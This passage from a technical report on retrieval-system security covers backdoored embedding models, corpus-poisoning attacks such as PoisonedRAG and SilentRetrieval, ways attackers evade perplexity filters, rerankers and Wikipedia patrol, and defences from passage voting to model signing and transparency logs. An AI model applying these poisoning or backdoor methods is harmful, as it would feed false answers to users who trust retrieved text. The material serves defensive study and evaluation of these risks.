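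The researchers also consider it nearly impossible to find the trigger by working backwards from the model, as some detectors do, because only a handful of questions activate it. That seems plausible, but they don't report testing it.

### Several retrievers together

Dai and colleagues tried combining the edited retriever with keyword search. The attack still succeeded 90% of the time. But their formula gave the edited retriever most of the influence:

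score = 0.3 × keyword score + 0.7 × vector score

Suppose the planted instruction shares no words with the question and scores 0 for keywords and 1 for its vector, while a correct passage scores 1 for keywords and 0.5 for its vector. With weights of 0.3 for keywords and 0.7 for vectors, the instruction wins by 0.70 to 0.65. With equal weights, it would lose by 0.50 to 0.75. The test therefore shows that giving keywords a small weight isn't enough, but it doesn't show whether more even weights would be.

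A second embedding model from an unrelated publisher should do better if the system requires both models to rank a passage highly. The clean model would be unlikely to return an instruction unrelated to the question. It could still return the false passages because they are on the right subject, so the attacker would be limited to ordinary corpus poisoning.

A reranker from a trusted source could remove the instruction in the same way, but a reranker is usually another downloaded model. In a small trial with 50 questions, Dai and colleagues edited a reranker so that its relevance score for the planted instruction rose from 0.000 to 0.999.

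Defences that examine the retrieved text had mixed results. TrustRAG, which groups the retrieved passages and filters out suspicious ones, cut DisarmRAG's success rate to about 22%, but rewriting the planted instruction raised it again to about 72%. Filters for unnatural wording made little difference because the instruction was in plain English. Rewording the user's question before the search reduced the success rate on Natural Questions from 94% to 83%.

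### Does further training remove it?

Many teams fine-tune a downloaded model on their own documents, but a backdoor can survive this. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their edited Qwen model on clean pairs that excluded the target questions. The model still kept 81.5% of the edit's effect on MS MARCO, 85.7% on HotpotQA and 94.3% on Natural Questions, measured by how many planted passages reached the top five results.

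This was a fairly easy test for the backdoor to survive, because the researchers fine-tuned with LoRA, which adjusted matrices in the model's attention layers but not the matrices they had edited. Training all the weights might remove more of the backdoor. Chen and colleagues also reported in 2022 that their sentence-vector backdoor resisted later training, so a team shouldn't count on fine-tuning to clean a model it doesn't trust.

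Replacing the suspect model with the original publisher's version is more dependable. The team then has to embed its whole corpus again, and any planted passages will remain in it.

### Has anyone found one on a hub?

There is no known public case of someone finding a backdoored embedding model on a hub. Researchers built all the examples here for their own experiments.

The nearest precedent is PoisonGPT, a language model that the company Mithril Security edited to give a false answer and uploaded to Hugging Face in 2023 as a demonstration. According to Dai and colleagues, the edit lowered the model's accuracy on standard tests by less than 0.1%.

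The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist. The large scans of Hugging Face weren't designed to find an edited retriever. A user who got a wrong answer would be more likely to blame the document or the language model than the weights that ranked the passages.

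## How many planted passages does it take to change an answer?

Corpus poisoning changes only the text that a retrieval system searches, not the embedding model. Researchers have changed a system's answer to a chosen question by planting one to five passages among millions of genuine ones. The number an attacker needs depends on how many genuine passages answer the same question, how many passages the system gives its language model, and what that model learned in training.

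### Retrieved, then believed

The retriever has to return a planted passage for the chosen question, and the language model then has to base its answer on it.

In the toy example, the planted passage D scored 1.00 and outranked A, which scored 0.96. If the system returns only the best match, the language model receives only D. If it returns two passages, the model receives D and A and has to choose between them. An attacker who adds another passage with a score of 0.98 pushes A out of the results again. If a system returns *k* passages, an attacker who gets *k* planted ones above every genuine passage controls every passage the model receives.

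A high retrieval score doesn't help the attacker if the passage doesn't contain the false answer. The closest match to a question is usually the question itself, but a passage that only repeats the question gives the language model no false answer to copy. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested such passages on Natural Questions. The retriever returned them every time, but the system gave the attacker's answer for only 3% of questions.

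An earlier attack, published by Zhong and colleagues in 2023, had the same weakness. They generated meaningless strings of characters that a retriever would return for many different questions. According to *RevPRAG* (2024), they changed individual tokens to bring each string closer to a set of sample questions. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) adds that such passages often work on questions the attacker has never seen. When Zou and colleagues ran the attack on Natural Questions, the strings took up 99% of the places in the search results, but the system gave the attacker's answer only 1% of the time because the strings didn't state that answer.

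### Five passages among millions

Each PoisonedRAG passage has two parts, one that resembles the question and one that states the false answer in plausible prose. GPT-4 wrote the second part, usually within three attempts. In the simplest version, which needs no access to the retriever, the first part is a copy of the question.

Zou and colleagues chose 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three question sets and planted five passages for each one. The system gave a language model the five passages closest to the question. The table shows the results for the simplest version with Google's PaLM 2.

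| Question set | Genuine passages in the corpus | Planted share of the retrieved passages | Questions with the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 96% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 100% | 99% |
| MS MARCO | 8,841,823 | 89% | 91% |

The attacker planted five passages, about 0.0002% of the Natural Questions corpus. The language model receives only the five passages that the system retrieves, so the planted ones could make up the whole set. The success rate fell when the researchers made the system retrieve more than five, which brought in genuine passages. It also fell when they planted fewer than five.

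The researchers counted an attack as successful if the answer contained the attacker's claim anywhere, so an answer that mentioned the claim in order to reject it would have counted. When they checked GPT-4's answers to Natural Questions by hand, the success rate fell only slightly, from 97% to 92%.

False passages often worked even without the part that resembles the question. When only the rest of each passage was planted, the system gave the false answer to 57% of the questions from MS MARCO, 69% from Natural Questions and 100% from HotpotQA. So a hoax could end up in an answer even if its writer had never heard of retrieval. Most hoaxes would probably work less often than these passages, because GPT-4 wrote each one to answer a particular question.

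A larger corpus gave no protection in these tests. Zou and colleagues also split the English Wikipedia dump of 20 December 2018 into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words and planted five more for each question. The simplest version of the attack still succeeded 94% to 100% of the time. Its success rate was lower, at 52% to 72%, against an agent that wrote its own search queries.

They argue that an attacker could plant the passages by editing a few Wikipedia articles, and cite Carlini and colleagues' estimate that one well-timed edit has, on average, a 6.5% chance of getting into a dump. At that rate, an attacker who made five independent edits would have a 29% chance (1 − 0.935⁵) of getting at least one into the dump, and about a one-in-a-million chance of getting in all five. The attacker could put all five passages into a single edit, but editors would be more likely to notice 500 words that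 repeat the same claim. For attacks through Wikipedia edits, experiments with one planted passage are therefore a better guide than experiments with five.

### One passage per question

In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026) planted one passage for each question. The attack starts from the genuine passage closest to the question and changes some of its words, keeping the text fluent and close to the question. A language model then adds a sentence with the false claim in the same style.

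Qian compared this with four older attacks. One, GASLITE (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2025), pushes a passage up a retriever's results but doesn't try to steer the language model. Another, Joint-GCG, adapts its text to the retriever and the language model together. Qian ran all five attacks on 361,000 passages for Natural Questions, with Contriever as the retriever and Llama 2 as the language model. GPT-4 judged whether each answer endorsed the false claim.

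| Attack | Planted passage in the first ten results | Answer contained the claim | Answer endorsed the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | 72.3% | 51.2% | 38.4% |
| GASLITE | 76.8% | 58.7% | 44.1% |
| PoisonedRAG | 78.6% | 64.3% | 48.2% |
| Joint-GCG | 81.2% | 78.4% | 62.8% |
| SilentRetrieval | 84.6% | 68.9% | 57.5% |

PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 97% with five planted passages to 48% with one. Part of the drop comes from the stricter judge used for the one-passage result, which is 64% under the looser count. Planting three SilentRetrieval passages per question instead of one raised the share of answers that endorsed the planted claim from 57.5% to 69.2%.

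These figures probably overstate the effect of the planted claims. When Qian planted passages without the false claim, GPT-4 still counted 21.3% of the answers as successes, so the claim itself may account for only about 36 of SilentRetrieval's 57.5 percentage points. The same doubt applies to Zhong and colleagues' attack. Its strings state no false answer, but it succeeded 38.4% of the time in Qian's tests, compared with 1% in Zou and colleagues' tests. Qian attributes such results to the language model and judge that all the attacks shared.

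A single planted passage also competes with more passages in a larger corpus. When Qian increased the corpus from 100,000 passages to 21 million, the planted passage reached the first ten results 74.2% of the time, down from 86.4%. The share of answers that endorsed the claim fell more, from 59.8% to 41.5%, perhaps because the language model more often received good genuine passages alongside the planted one. The largest test used a sample of 1,500 questions.

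The attack's success also depended on how the question was worded. About a third of the successes disappeared when Qian reworded each question three times and counted an attack only if all three versions produced the false answer. A single passage written for five related questions appeared in the top ten results only 58.4% of the time.

An attacker who only wants to prevent an answer may not need to plant a convincing falsehood. Cui and Liu cite research in which a single planted document reliably made a system refuse to answer the question the attacker had chosen.

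### How public weights help an attacker

An attacker who downloads the victim's embedding model can compute the same similarity scores as the victim. They can embed the question and a draft passage, change a word in the passage, and see whether the score rises. They can also use the model's weights to calculate gradients, which estimate how much each possible change would raise the score, so they don't have to try changes at random.

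If the victim also uses a public corpus, the attacker can score the competing passages. In the toy example, they would know before planting anything that they had to beat a score of 0.96. They could skip embedding the corpus if precomputed vectors, such as Wikivecs, were made with the same model the victim used.

An attacker could easily identify the embedding models that many target systems use. For example, Zou and colleagues note that ChatRTX, NVIDIA's program for searching a user's own files, by default uses an embedding model that anyone can download from Hugging Face.

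In the experiments, though, access to the weights added little. On Natural Questions, copying the question into the planted passages already made them 96% of the passages retrieved. Using the weights raised that share to 100%, but the success rate stayed at 97%.

Access to the weights matters more when the passage has to read naturally. Qian adapted passages to Contriever and then tested them on five other retrievers. The passages reached the first ten results 84.6% of the time with Contriever and between 57.2% and 72.8% of the time with the others. The rates were 64.7% for OpenAI's commercial model and 57.2% for Cohere's, both of which have secret weights. Keeping an embedding model secret makes the attack harder, but an attacker can adapt passages to a public model instead.

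### Would Wikipedia's editors notice?

A planted passage also has to stay in the source until somebody copies it. Qian asked three volunteers with experience editing Wikipedia whether each of 150 passages, laid out as Wikipedia paragraphs, would probably survive new page patrol, Wikipedia's check on new articles. The passages came from three attacks, 50 from each. The volunteers thought 78% of SilentRetrieval's passages would probably survive, compared with 34% of PoisonedRAG's and 12% of those made with Zhong and colleagues' method.

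With 50 passages per attack, chance alone puts a range of roughly 65% to 87% around the first figure. The volunteers also judged no genuine paragraphs, so we don't know how many of those they would have passed. Qian warns that the volunteers may not be typical patrollers, and that the test left out the account behind an edit, its history, the surrounding article and the editors who come across it later. The result is evidence that the passages look plausible, but it doesn't show that an attacker could keep them on Wikipedia.

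A second, larger test did include genuine text. Ten people with experience of language research rated 600 passages, 150 of each kind. They found 11 of the genuine passages suspicious, 22 of SilentRetrieval's, 85 of PoisonedRAG's and 125 of those made with Zhong and colleagues' method. The gap between 11 and 22 is just small enough that it could plausibly be due to chance.

Both tests measured only how a passage reads, and an editor who looks up the claim has a better chance of catching it.

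### Language models that check what they read

The main objection to these results is that a language model can disregard what the retriever gives it. Before building their attack on the retriever, Dai and colleagues tested five older attacks, including GASLITE and two versions of PoisonedRAG, on systems whose instructions told the model to be careful. They report that commonly used instructions cut the attacks' average success rate from 82.3% to 22.3%.

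The detailed results show a large fall, though not exactly those two figures. The next table averages the Natural Questions results for all five attacks on five language models.

| Extra instruction to the language model | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Keep the answer short | 73.6% |
| None | 56.0% |
| Use real-world knowledge | 35.1% |
| Check the passages for false information | 32.5% |
| Check the passages and use real-world knowledge | 22.9% |

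The 82.3% figure averages only GASLITE and the two versions of PoisonedRAG, on systems that asked for short answers. With both careful instructions instead, the same three attacks averaged 26.1%. A system with no extra instruction is a fairer baseline. Compared with that, the two careful instructions, only a sentence or two of text, still cut the average for all five attacks by more than half, from 56.0% to 22.9%.

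Short answers may help the attacker because they leave no room for the correct answer alongside the planted one. Many products prompt the model for short answers, and attacks on a system that did so while giving both careful instructions had an average success rate of 31.1%.

The success rate also depended on the language model. With both careful instructions, the simplest version of PoisonedRAG succeeded 44% of the time against GPT-4o mini and 17% against QwQ, a model that reasons before it answers. PoisonedRAG's original 97% is therefore a poor estimate for a well-configured system in 2026. An attacker who can also tamper with the retriever can overcome much of this caution, as DisarmRAG did.

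### Questions the model can't answer by itself

A model can recognise a false answer most easily when it has already learned the true one. The questions in these experiments mostly concern facts from Wikipedia and other public web pages, which were probably in a large language model's training data. Qian found that about 18% of SilentRetrieval's failures involved well-established facts, such as the speed of light, for which the model relied on what it had learned in training instead of the planted passage.

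Companies often build retrieval systems to answer questions whose answers a language model can't have learned in training, such as those about a firm's new travel policy or yesterday's news. Telling the model to use real-world knowledge helps little with these questions. Telling it to check the passages can still help if a genuine passage contradicts the planted one, but not if planted passages fill all five places. The attack's success rate on such questions is probably higher than 22.9%, but Dai and colleagues didn't test them separately, so their results don't show how much higher.

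Telling a model to rely on what it learned in training can also cause mistakes. Suppose a company replaced its chief executive last month and the corpus correctly names the new one. A model trained a year ago may reject the correct passage and name the predecessor, because it can't always distinguish a true report of the change from a planted false one.

The model's training data may also come from the same source as the corpus. Developers train language models on Wikipedia too, so a hoax that lasted for years could be in both. The model's answer without retrieval might then agree with the false passage.

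### Letting the passages vote

Another defence, used by RobustRAG (2024), has the language model answer the question separately from each retrieved passage and then picks the most common answer. A planted passage can therefore corrupt only the answer based on it.

Suppose that *c* of the retrieved passages lead to the correct answer and *m* planted ones lead to the attacker's. The correct answer wins the vote if

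*c* > *m*

If the vote is between one planted passage and three genuine ones that agree, the correct answer wins three to one. If only one genuine passage contains the answer, the vote is tied. Obscure subjects may have only one such passage or none, so voting protects them less than famous ones. PoisonedRAG's five passages would win every vote in which they took all five places.

Qian tested a version of this defence against a single planted passage. Voting among five passages reduced the share of answers that endorsed the false claim from 57.5% to 38.2%, and voting among ten reduced it to 31.4%. The system took five times as long with five passages and ten times as long with ten. It also can't easily answer a question that requires combining two passages, as most HotpotQA questions do.

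Qian then combined voting among five passages with keyword search and a reranker. The rate fell to 25.6%, but the delay was six times the usual. Qian recorded a rate of 21.3% for passages with no false claim, so the combination may have removed most of the attack's real effect. However, that background rate could also be lower with the defences on.

### Filters and rerankers

A filter tries to remove planted passages before the language model reads them. Many filters use perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of *n* words,

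perplexity = exp[ −(1/*n*) Σᵢ log *P*(*wᵢ* | the words before *wᵢ*) ]

Qian measured the perplexity of each attack's passages. A passage has a perplexity of 30 if a language model gives every word a probability of 1 in 30, and random characters score much higher. Qian also tried two filters, one that flagged any passage with a perplexity above 50 and one that used GPT-4 to assess each passage.

| Passages | Average perplexity | Share above the limit of 50 | Share that GPT-4 flagged |
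|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 28.4 | Just under 5% | Not given |
| Zhong and colleagues | 847.2 | 94.2% | 89.3% |
| PoisonedRAG | 412.6 | 78.6% | 71.4% |
| GASLITE | 38.6 | 12.3% | 24.6% |
| SilentRetrieval | 32.4 | 8.7% | 14.2% |

SilentRetrieval did well against the first filter partly because Qian designed its passages to stay below the filter's limit. When Qian set the attack's target to 30 instead, it still reached the first ten results 76.3% of the time, so a stricter filter wouldn't stop it. A stricter filter would also remove more genuine text. Even with a limit of 50, filtering a corpus of 21 million similar passages would remove up to about a million genuine ones.

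Other researchers' measurements differ widely. Zou and colleagues found that perplexity couldn't reliably separate PoisonedRAG's passages from genuine ones. Qian may have tested the version that alters words to suit the retriever, which reads less naturally than the version that copies the question. Dai and colleagues measured a perplexity of 2,818 for GASLITE, compared with Qian's 38.6, but they used the attack to attach an instruction to questions on unrelated subjects. The attack may have to add more unnatural text when a passage's subject is further from the question's.

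Some simpler defences did little against PoisonedRAG. Removing exact duplicates changed nothing, because GPT-4 had worded each passage differently. Rewording the question before the search lowered the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 97% to 87%. Two more elaborate systems, Self-RAG and CRAG, which check whether retrieved passages are relevant and useful, still gave the attacker's answer 73% to 87% of the time. Planted passages are relevant to the question, so a relevance check is unlikely to reject them.

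TrustRAG, the filter that groups similar passages, did better. In tests by Dai and colleagues, PoisonedRAG succeeded against it 18% of the time, compared with roughly 40–50% in their main tests with GPT-4o mini.

Rerankers gave moderate protection. In Qian's tests, a small reranker reduced the share of answers that endorsed the claim from 57.5% to 46.8%, and adding keyword search reduced it further to 41.5%. But rerankers are often public models too. When Qian adapted the passages to the same type of reranker as the victim's, the share with the reranker alone rose to 51.2%, though each passage took 42 minutes to prepare instead of 15. Qian didn't test adapted passages against larger rerankers, which had kept out more of the original ones.

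*RevPRAG* looks for signs of poisoning in the language model's internal activity while it answers. A company that uses a closed model through an online service usually can't see that activity.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its passage

If a planted passage gets past these defences, the operator still needs to find and remove it. Cui and Liu developed a method for this that works even if the retriever and the language model are closed. The system records each question, the retrieved passages and the exact prompt. After somebody reports a bad answer, the method hides suspicious stretches of text in the recorded passages and runs the language model again. If the bad answer disappears when one stretch is hidden, that stretch probably contributed to it.

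Most earlier methods identify a whole planted passage. Cui and Liu try to find the exact words within it, so that an operator can remove one false sentence and keep the rest of an otherwise correct paragraph. In tests with five kinds of attack and six language models, they report a better balance than earlier methods between finding planted text and avoiding false positives.

Tracing can be harder when several planted passages support the same false answer. If there are three, hiding any one of them may change nothing because the other two remain. An operator could test every combination, but even five passages give 31 combinations to hide, and testing separate sentences would add more. The method therefore has to choose which stretches of text to test.

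The method also starts only after someone notices a bad answer and reports it honestly. Users are least likely to do this for an obscure question, where they have no reason to doubt the answer. An operator who finds the planted sentence can delete it from their own index, but the sentence remains in the copies of the dataset that others have downloaded.

### From a real edit to an answer

Zou and colleagues, Qian, and Dai and colleagues all planted passages in their own copies of a corpus. None of them traced a real public edit from a snapshot to a dataset on a hub and then to an answer. Zou and colleagues came fairly close by using a real Wikipedia dump, but they added finished passages to their own database.

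In the experiments, each planted passage entered the index whole. A real edit to Wikipedia would be harder to plant intact, since splitting articles every 100 words may cut the paragraph in two and separate the words that match the question from the false claim. The attacker can't fully control where the cuts fall, because adding or removing words earlier in the article moves every later cut.

In the experiments, the genuine passages stayed in the corpus and competed with the planted ones. Someone who edits a Wikipedia article can replace the correct sentence instead of adding a competing passage. In the toy example, the editor would rewrite passage A and wouldn't need to add D. The system could then retrieve the correct answer only if another passage also contained it.

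If a single edit has a 6.5% chance of entering the dump and then a 41.5% chance of changing the answer in a corpus of 21 million passages, as the published rates suggest, its combined chance is very roughly 2.7%. The true figure could be well above or below this because the 6.5% is a lower bound, the 41.5% probably includes answers that the planted claim didn't cause, and an edit that manipulates a retriever may be easier or harder for editors to spot than an ordinary bad edit.

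Researchers could measure the whole route without planting anything. The Wikipedia text of 1 November 2023 contains errors that editors have since removed. A team could find some of these errors in the articles' histories, ask a system built on that text about them, and count how often it repeats them.

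## Which checks show where text and weights came from?

Inspecting a file often doesn't reveal whether somebody has changed it, because edited weights and planted passages can closely resemble genuine ones. Developers can instead compare the file with a record made elsewhere. How useful the comparison is depends on who made the record and what it covers.

### Hashes and pinned commits

The usual hash function, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 64-character hash. Nobody knows how to make a different file with the same hash, so a developer who finds a match can be practically certain that the file hasn't changed.

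Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)* describes a command that compares the files on a developer's computer with the hub's checksums. It can detect a damaged download or a file that somebody altered after it arrived. But an intruder who replaces a model on the hub may also be able to replace its checksum, and the command would then miss the change. Developers get a more independent check if they record the checksums when they test a model and compare every later download with them.

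Pinning a download to a commit relies on hashes too. Git computes a commit's identifier roughly as

identifier = H(file names and hashes, previous identifier, author, date, message)

where H is the hash function. If one letter in a configuration file changes, so does that file's hash, and therefore the commit's identifier. Hugging Face stores large files outside git and puts their SHA-256 hashes in small pointer files, so the identifier covers the weights as well. Git itself mostly uses an older function, SHA-1, for which researchers produced two different files with the same hash in 2017. That method requires an attacker to prepare both files in advance, so it doesn't let a stranger imitate somebody else's existing commit.

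Hugging Face's example of the setting for choosing a dataset revision uses "v1.1", a tag that the owner could later move. A developer who copied the example would be less protected than one who used a full commit identifier.

Hashes and pins keep a file the same, so if the first version contained a backdoor or a hoax, they preserve that too.

### Signatures

A list of hashes is more useful if users can confirm who published it. OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, has a standard for this called OpenSSF Model Signing. The signing program hashes every file in a folder, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). One signature can therefore cover the weights, tokenizer, configuration files and datasets.

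*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack on systems that sign the weights but leave templates and other supporting files unsigned. Signing the whole bundle prevents the attack, but the paper reports that publishers on open hubs rarely do this. Supporting files matter for embedding models because a small configuration file controls how the model pools its token vectors.

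Sigstore, a free signing service, lets publishers sign files without having to keep a signing key safe for years. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as Google or GitHub, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new key to that account for about ten minutes. The publisher signs the files and discards the key. Sigstore then records the signature in a public log, which *Sentry* (2025) describes as part of the verification process.

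The person who checks the signature has to specify whose it should be. The commands for checking a model in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* have the user enter both the signer's expected identity and the service that confirms it. Without that step, the fake Privacy Filter could have passed with a valid signature from Open-OSS, the account that published it.

A signature also can't show what happened before the signing. OpenSSF points out that nothing on Kaggle or Hugging Face shows whether an uploaded model matches the one its makers meant to train. If the makers sign a backdoored model, knowingly or not, the signature is still valid.

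### Signing on the hubs

NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Going by that statement, it has not signed models there on behalf of other publishers. Most embedding models reach users through Hugging Face.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a Google prototype in which Kaggle signs each model during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity, and displays whether the signature is valid. Users can also check the signature themselves. Publishers don't have to do anything new, which should help adoption. But a thief with the uploader's login would also get a valid signature, and so might an intruder with enough control over the hub. The case study doesn't report how many models were signed or mention signing text corpora.

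Hugging Face offers an older method, in which the publisher signs a git commit with a personal key. According to Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG*, the commit gets a "Verified" badge if the signature matches a public key in the publisher's account. The badge is useful because git alone lets anyone commit under another person's name. However, in *Location of Public GPG Keys*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user found that the site didn't publish these keys, so outsiders who checked a commit themselves could get a different result from the website's.

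This signing is optional. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found no stated signing policy on Hugging Face, whereas Maven Central, the main hub for Java packages, has required signatures since 2005. Publishers can add an OpenSSF signature to a Hugging Face repository as an ordinary file, but users have to know it exists and run the check. Sigstore still classes the software for this, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), as alpha, an early stage of development.

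### Does everyone receive the same file?

A dishonest publisher could sign two versions of a corpus and send the altered one to a single customer. Both signatures would be valid. A transparency log, a public list that its operator can only add to, makes this easier to discover.

The log combines the hashes of its entries in pairs until one is left, called the root. With four entries whose hashes are *h*₁ to *h*₄,

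root = H( H(*h*₁, *h*₂), H(*h*₃, *h*₄) )

To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator supplies *h*₄ and H(*h*₁, *h*₂). The user combines them with *h*₃ and checks that the result equals the root. If the operator had changed any of the four entries, the root would be different. Even in a log of a billion entries, a proof needs only about 30 hashes, or just under a kilobyte. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's.

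The operator could still show different roots to different people. Independent monitors and witnesses guard against this by recording and comparing the roots they receive. For this reason, Josefsson (2026), in *Best practices for signature verifcation*, doesn't consider Sigstore's dependence on one central log a major problem.

Someone also has to read the log. If a thief signed a model as sentence-transformers, the log would record the signature, but the maintainers would notice only if they were checking for signatures they hadn't made. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) says that Sigstore's log records who signed a file but not which hub delivered it. A hub could send one user an old version with known errors, and that version's signature would still be valid.

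Hugging Face's checksum command compares files only with what the hub supplies at the time, so one user can't tell whether another has received different files. Google runs a log that addresses this problem for the Go programming language. It records a hash for each version of a public package, and Go's software checks downloads against it by default. A model hub could keep a similar log for each repository and commit, so that everyone who requested a given commit would check their files against the same entry.

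*Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) suggests logging the hashes of training datasets before training starts. A developer couldn't later swap a cleaner dataset into the records. Outsiders would still need the data itself to search for planted text.

### Build records, and why converted models lack them

A build record describes how somebody made a file. The main standard for these records is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), the records contain who or what ran the build, the instructions and settings, and the hashes of the inputs. For a Wikipedia corpus, a record could link the hash of the finished dataset to the hash of the export and the exact version of the cleaning script. The model card of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 lists the training sets and script, but it has no hashes to show which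 copies of the data the trainers used.

The strength of a build record depends on who could forge it. SLSA's lowest build level requires only that a record exist. The highest level requires a separate build service to create and sign the record, and to protect the signing key from the people who run the build.

Many users run a converted copy of a model, and a signature on the original doesn't cover that copy. Ente's app, for example, gets its embedding model from ggml-org, which publishes models in the compact GGUF format. Whoever converts a model can sign the result, but that signature shows only who converted it. To confirm that they converted it honestly, somebody has to repeat the conversion and get exactly the same file.

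For *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two had no GGUF weights. None of the other 198 recorded the full build environment, such as the compiler and its settings for decimal arithmetic, and only 19 model cards included the release of the conversion software. By the strict standard that all inputs must be on record, they could verify none of the 198.

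They then tried to rebuild eight compressed files from four repositories that had disclosed more than most. They couldn't reproduce any of the files in the most common format from the information on the cards alone. After they worked out two missing settings, they reproduced seven of the eight exactly on one type of processor and five on another. The main obstacle was poor record-keeping, which publishers could fix easily. Changing one compiler setting made the tested computers produce identical files and raised the language model's perplexity by only 0.06%.

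These were language models, but an embedding model in GGUF goes through the same kind of conversion. For comparison, Liu and Tsai note that volunteers can exactly rebuild over 96% of the packages in one version of Debian. It took Debian's developers about a decade to reach that level.

### Records that describe datasets

Publishers can describe a dataset in several formats, some for people and some for programs:

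| Record | What it can contain | Main gap for a retrieval corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset card | Sources, dates, cleaning and known problems, in ordinary prose | Publishers can leave it blank, and nobody has to check it |
| Croissant | Files, columns, licence, and a hash for each file | Usually describes the dataset as a whole, without the history of each sentence |
| SPDX 3.0 dataset entry | How the publisher collected and processed the data, known biases, and which models trained on it | Depends on what the publisher enters |
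| CycloneDX data entry | Contents, sensitivity, and the people responsible | Lists the corpus without showing who changed its text |

*Learning From the Best* (2026) cites a study that scored model cards from 0 to 5 and found higher scores among the 1,000 most downloaded models than among the 1,000 least downloaded. A fuller card gives a reader more claims to check, though it isn't necessarily accurate.

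Croissant comes from MLCommons, an industry consortium. Hugging Face and Kaggle both produce Croissant files for datasets. In the files Hugging Face generated in 2024, a link to an online discussion appeared in place of the repository's hash. A program could use these files to find a dataset's columns, but not to confirm its contents.

SPDX and CycloneDX are formats for bills of materials, which list the components of a product. If a corpus turns out to be poisoned, a company can search its bills of materials for every product that uses the corpus. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that such a list doesn't record how a change came about or whether a person reviewed it. Some tools now compile the list from running systems. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) describes one, kBs-aibom, which covers retrieval systems. It distinguishes what a publisher declared from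 what the tool inferred, a difference that a developer could easily overlook in an ordinary list.

Most systems keep no verifiable link between a corpus's vectors and their source text. In *VectorSmuggle*, Wanger (2026) surveyed the documentation of seven vector storage products and found that none checked whether a vector had changed or where it came from, although an operator could add such a check. Wanger proposes VectorPin, which signs a hash of each vector together with a hash of its source text and the name of the embedding model. This would reveal swapped rows that could make a system return the wrong Wikivecs article.

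The signature and two hashes take up at least 128 bytes, about 4% of the size of a 768-number vector in the usual format. VectorPin can't help if the text was already false when the operator signed it, or if somebody steals the signing key. The operator would also need a signed list of the whole index to detect deleted passages, because separate signatures don't reveal them.

### What Wikimedia records about each article

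Wikimedia's structured dataset has a record for every article, which the general formats usually lack. Wikimedia Enterprise says that turning Wikipedia's source text into plain prose usually discards who created a revision and when. The structured dataset keeps this information along with the revision number, and adds three scores from machine-learning models:

- Revert risk estimates how likely editors are to undo the latest edit.
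- Reference risk concerns how reliable the cited websites are.
- Reference need estimates how much of the text lacks a citation it should have.

A sample record in Wikimedia Enterprise's documentation describes an edit by a bot that reformatted a link and had made about 3.6 million edits. The edit had a revert risk of 0.157, and the article had a reference risk of 0 and a reference need of 0.165. In a user's test copy on Hugging Face, an edit described as adding "#" to a title had a revert risk of 0.405. A corpus builder who excluded every article with a revert risk above 0.4 would lose that whole article because of a harmless-looking edit.

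Wikimedia Enterprise's *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* presents revert risk as a vandalism score. The score can help with fresh vandalism, but it applies only to the latest edit. If somebody adds a false sentence in January and a bot reformats a link in March, a dataset taken in May still contains the false sentence, but with the low score of the bot's edit. A filter on revert risk would therefore miss most of the long-lived hoaxes that end up in snapshots.

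Reference risk probably rates websites rather than individual papers. If so, it has a similar weakness, because a retracted paper on a respected journal's site would look safe.

The filter could also remove a lot of good text. Suppose that 2% of the 7.6 million English articles have a bad latest edit, and that the filter catches 80% of these but also flags 5% of the others. It would remove about 122,000 articles with bad edits and 372,000 without, so about three-quarters of the removals would be mistakes. These rates are invented, but the problem arises whenever bad edits are rare.

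Some contributors would probably lose more than others. A model that predicts reverts learns from what editors have undone, including any good work they rejected unfairly. Halfaker and others found in 2013 that Wikipedia had become more likely to reject well-meaning newcomers. Requiring editors to have made 500 edits would exclude a specialist who joined to correct one article. Filtering on reference need could remove articles about places and cultures with few published sources, even if the text was correct.

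Wikimedia Enterprise also flags articles about breaking news. These articles change quickly and contain more unsettled claims, but a corpus without them couldn't answer many questions about current events.

A corpus builder could reduce the damage by replacing a flagged revision with the previous one instead of dropping the article. Wikimedia Enterprise's data service gives the previous revision's number, so a program can fetch that version from Wikipedia. If the filter was wrong, the corpus would lose only one edit. The builder could also wait a month, check which flagged edits editors had reverted, and adjust the filter's threshold for each group of contributors.

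These checks are easiest for English and French, the two languages in the hub dataset. By February 2026, Wikimedia Enterprise offered its own structured snapshots in nine languages, including Welsh and Indonesian but not Greenlandic, whose Wikipedia filled up with bad machine translations.

### What governments ask for

*AI Data Security*, published in May 2025 by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI with partner agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the most detailed official advice on these checks. It advises organisations to check hashes when they download data, sign a dataset when they take it in, and keep a signed record of changes that nobody can rewrite. It also advises them to use Wikipedia snapshots only if a trusted party has verified them, but it doesn't name anyone who does this.

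Some of the agencies' advice is hard to apply to public text. They want the person who makes each revision to sign it, but Wikipedia's editors don't sign their edits cryptographically. The agencies also recommend a formal certificate that a dataset contains no known compromised data, but a publisher could honestly certify a corpus that contains an undiscovered hoax.

The agencies' document says that an attacker could poison "as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia", which presents 6.5% as a maximum. Carlini and colleagues gave that figure as a lower bound on the average chance that one well-timed edit gets into a dump.

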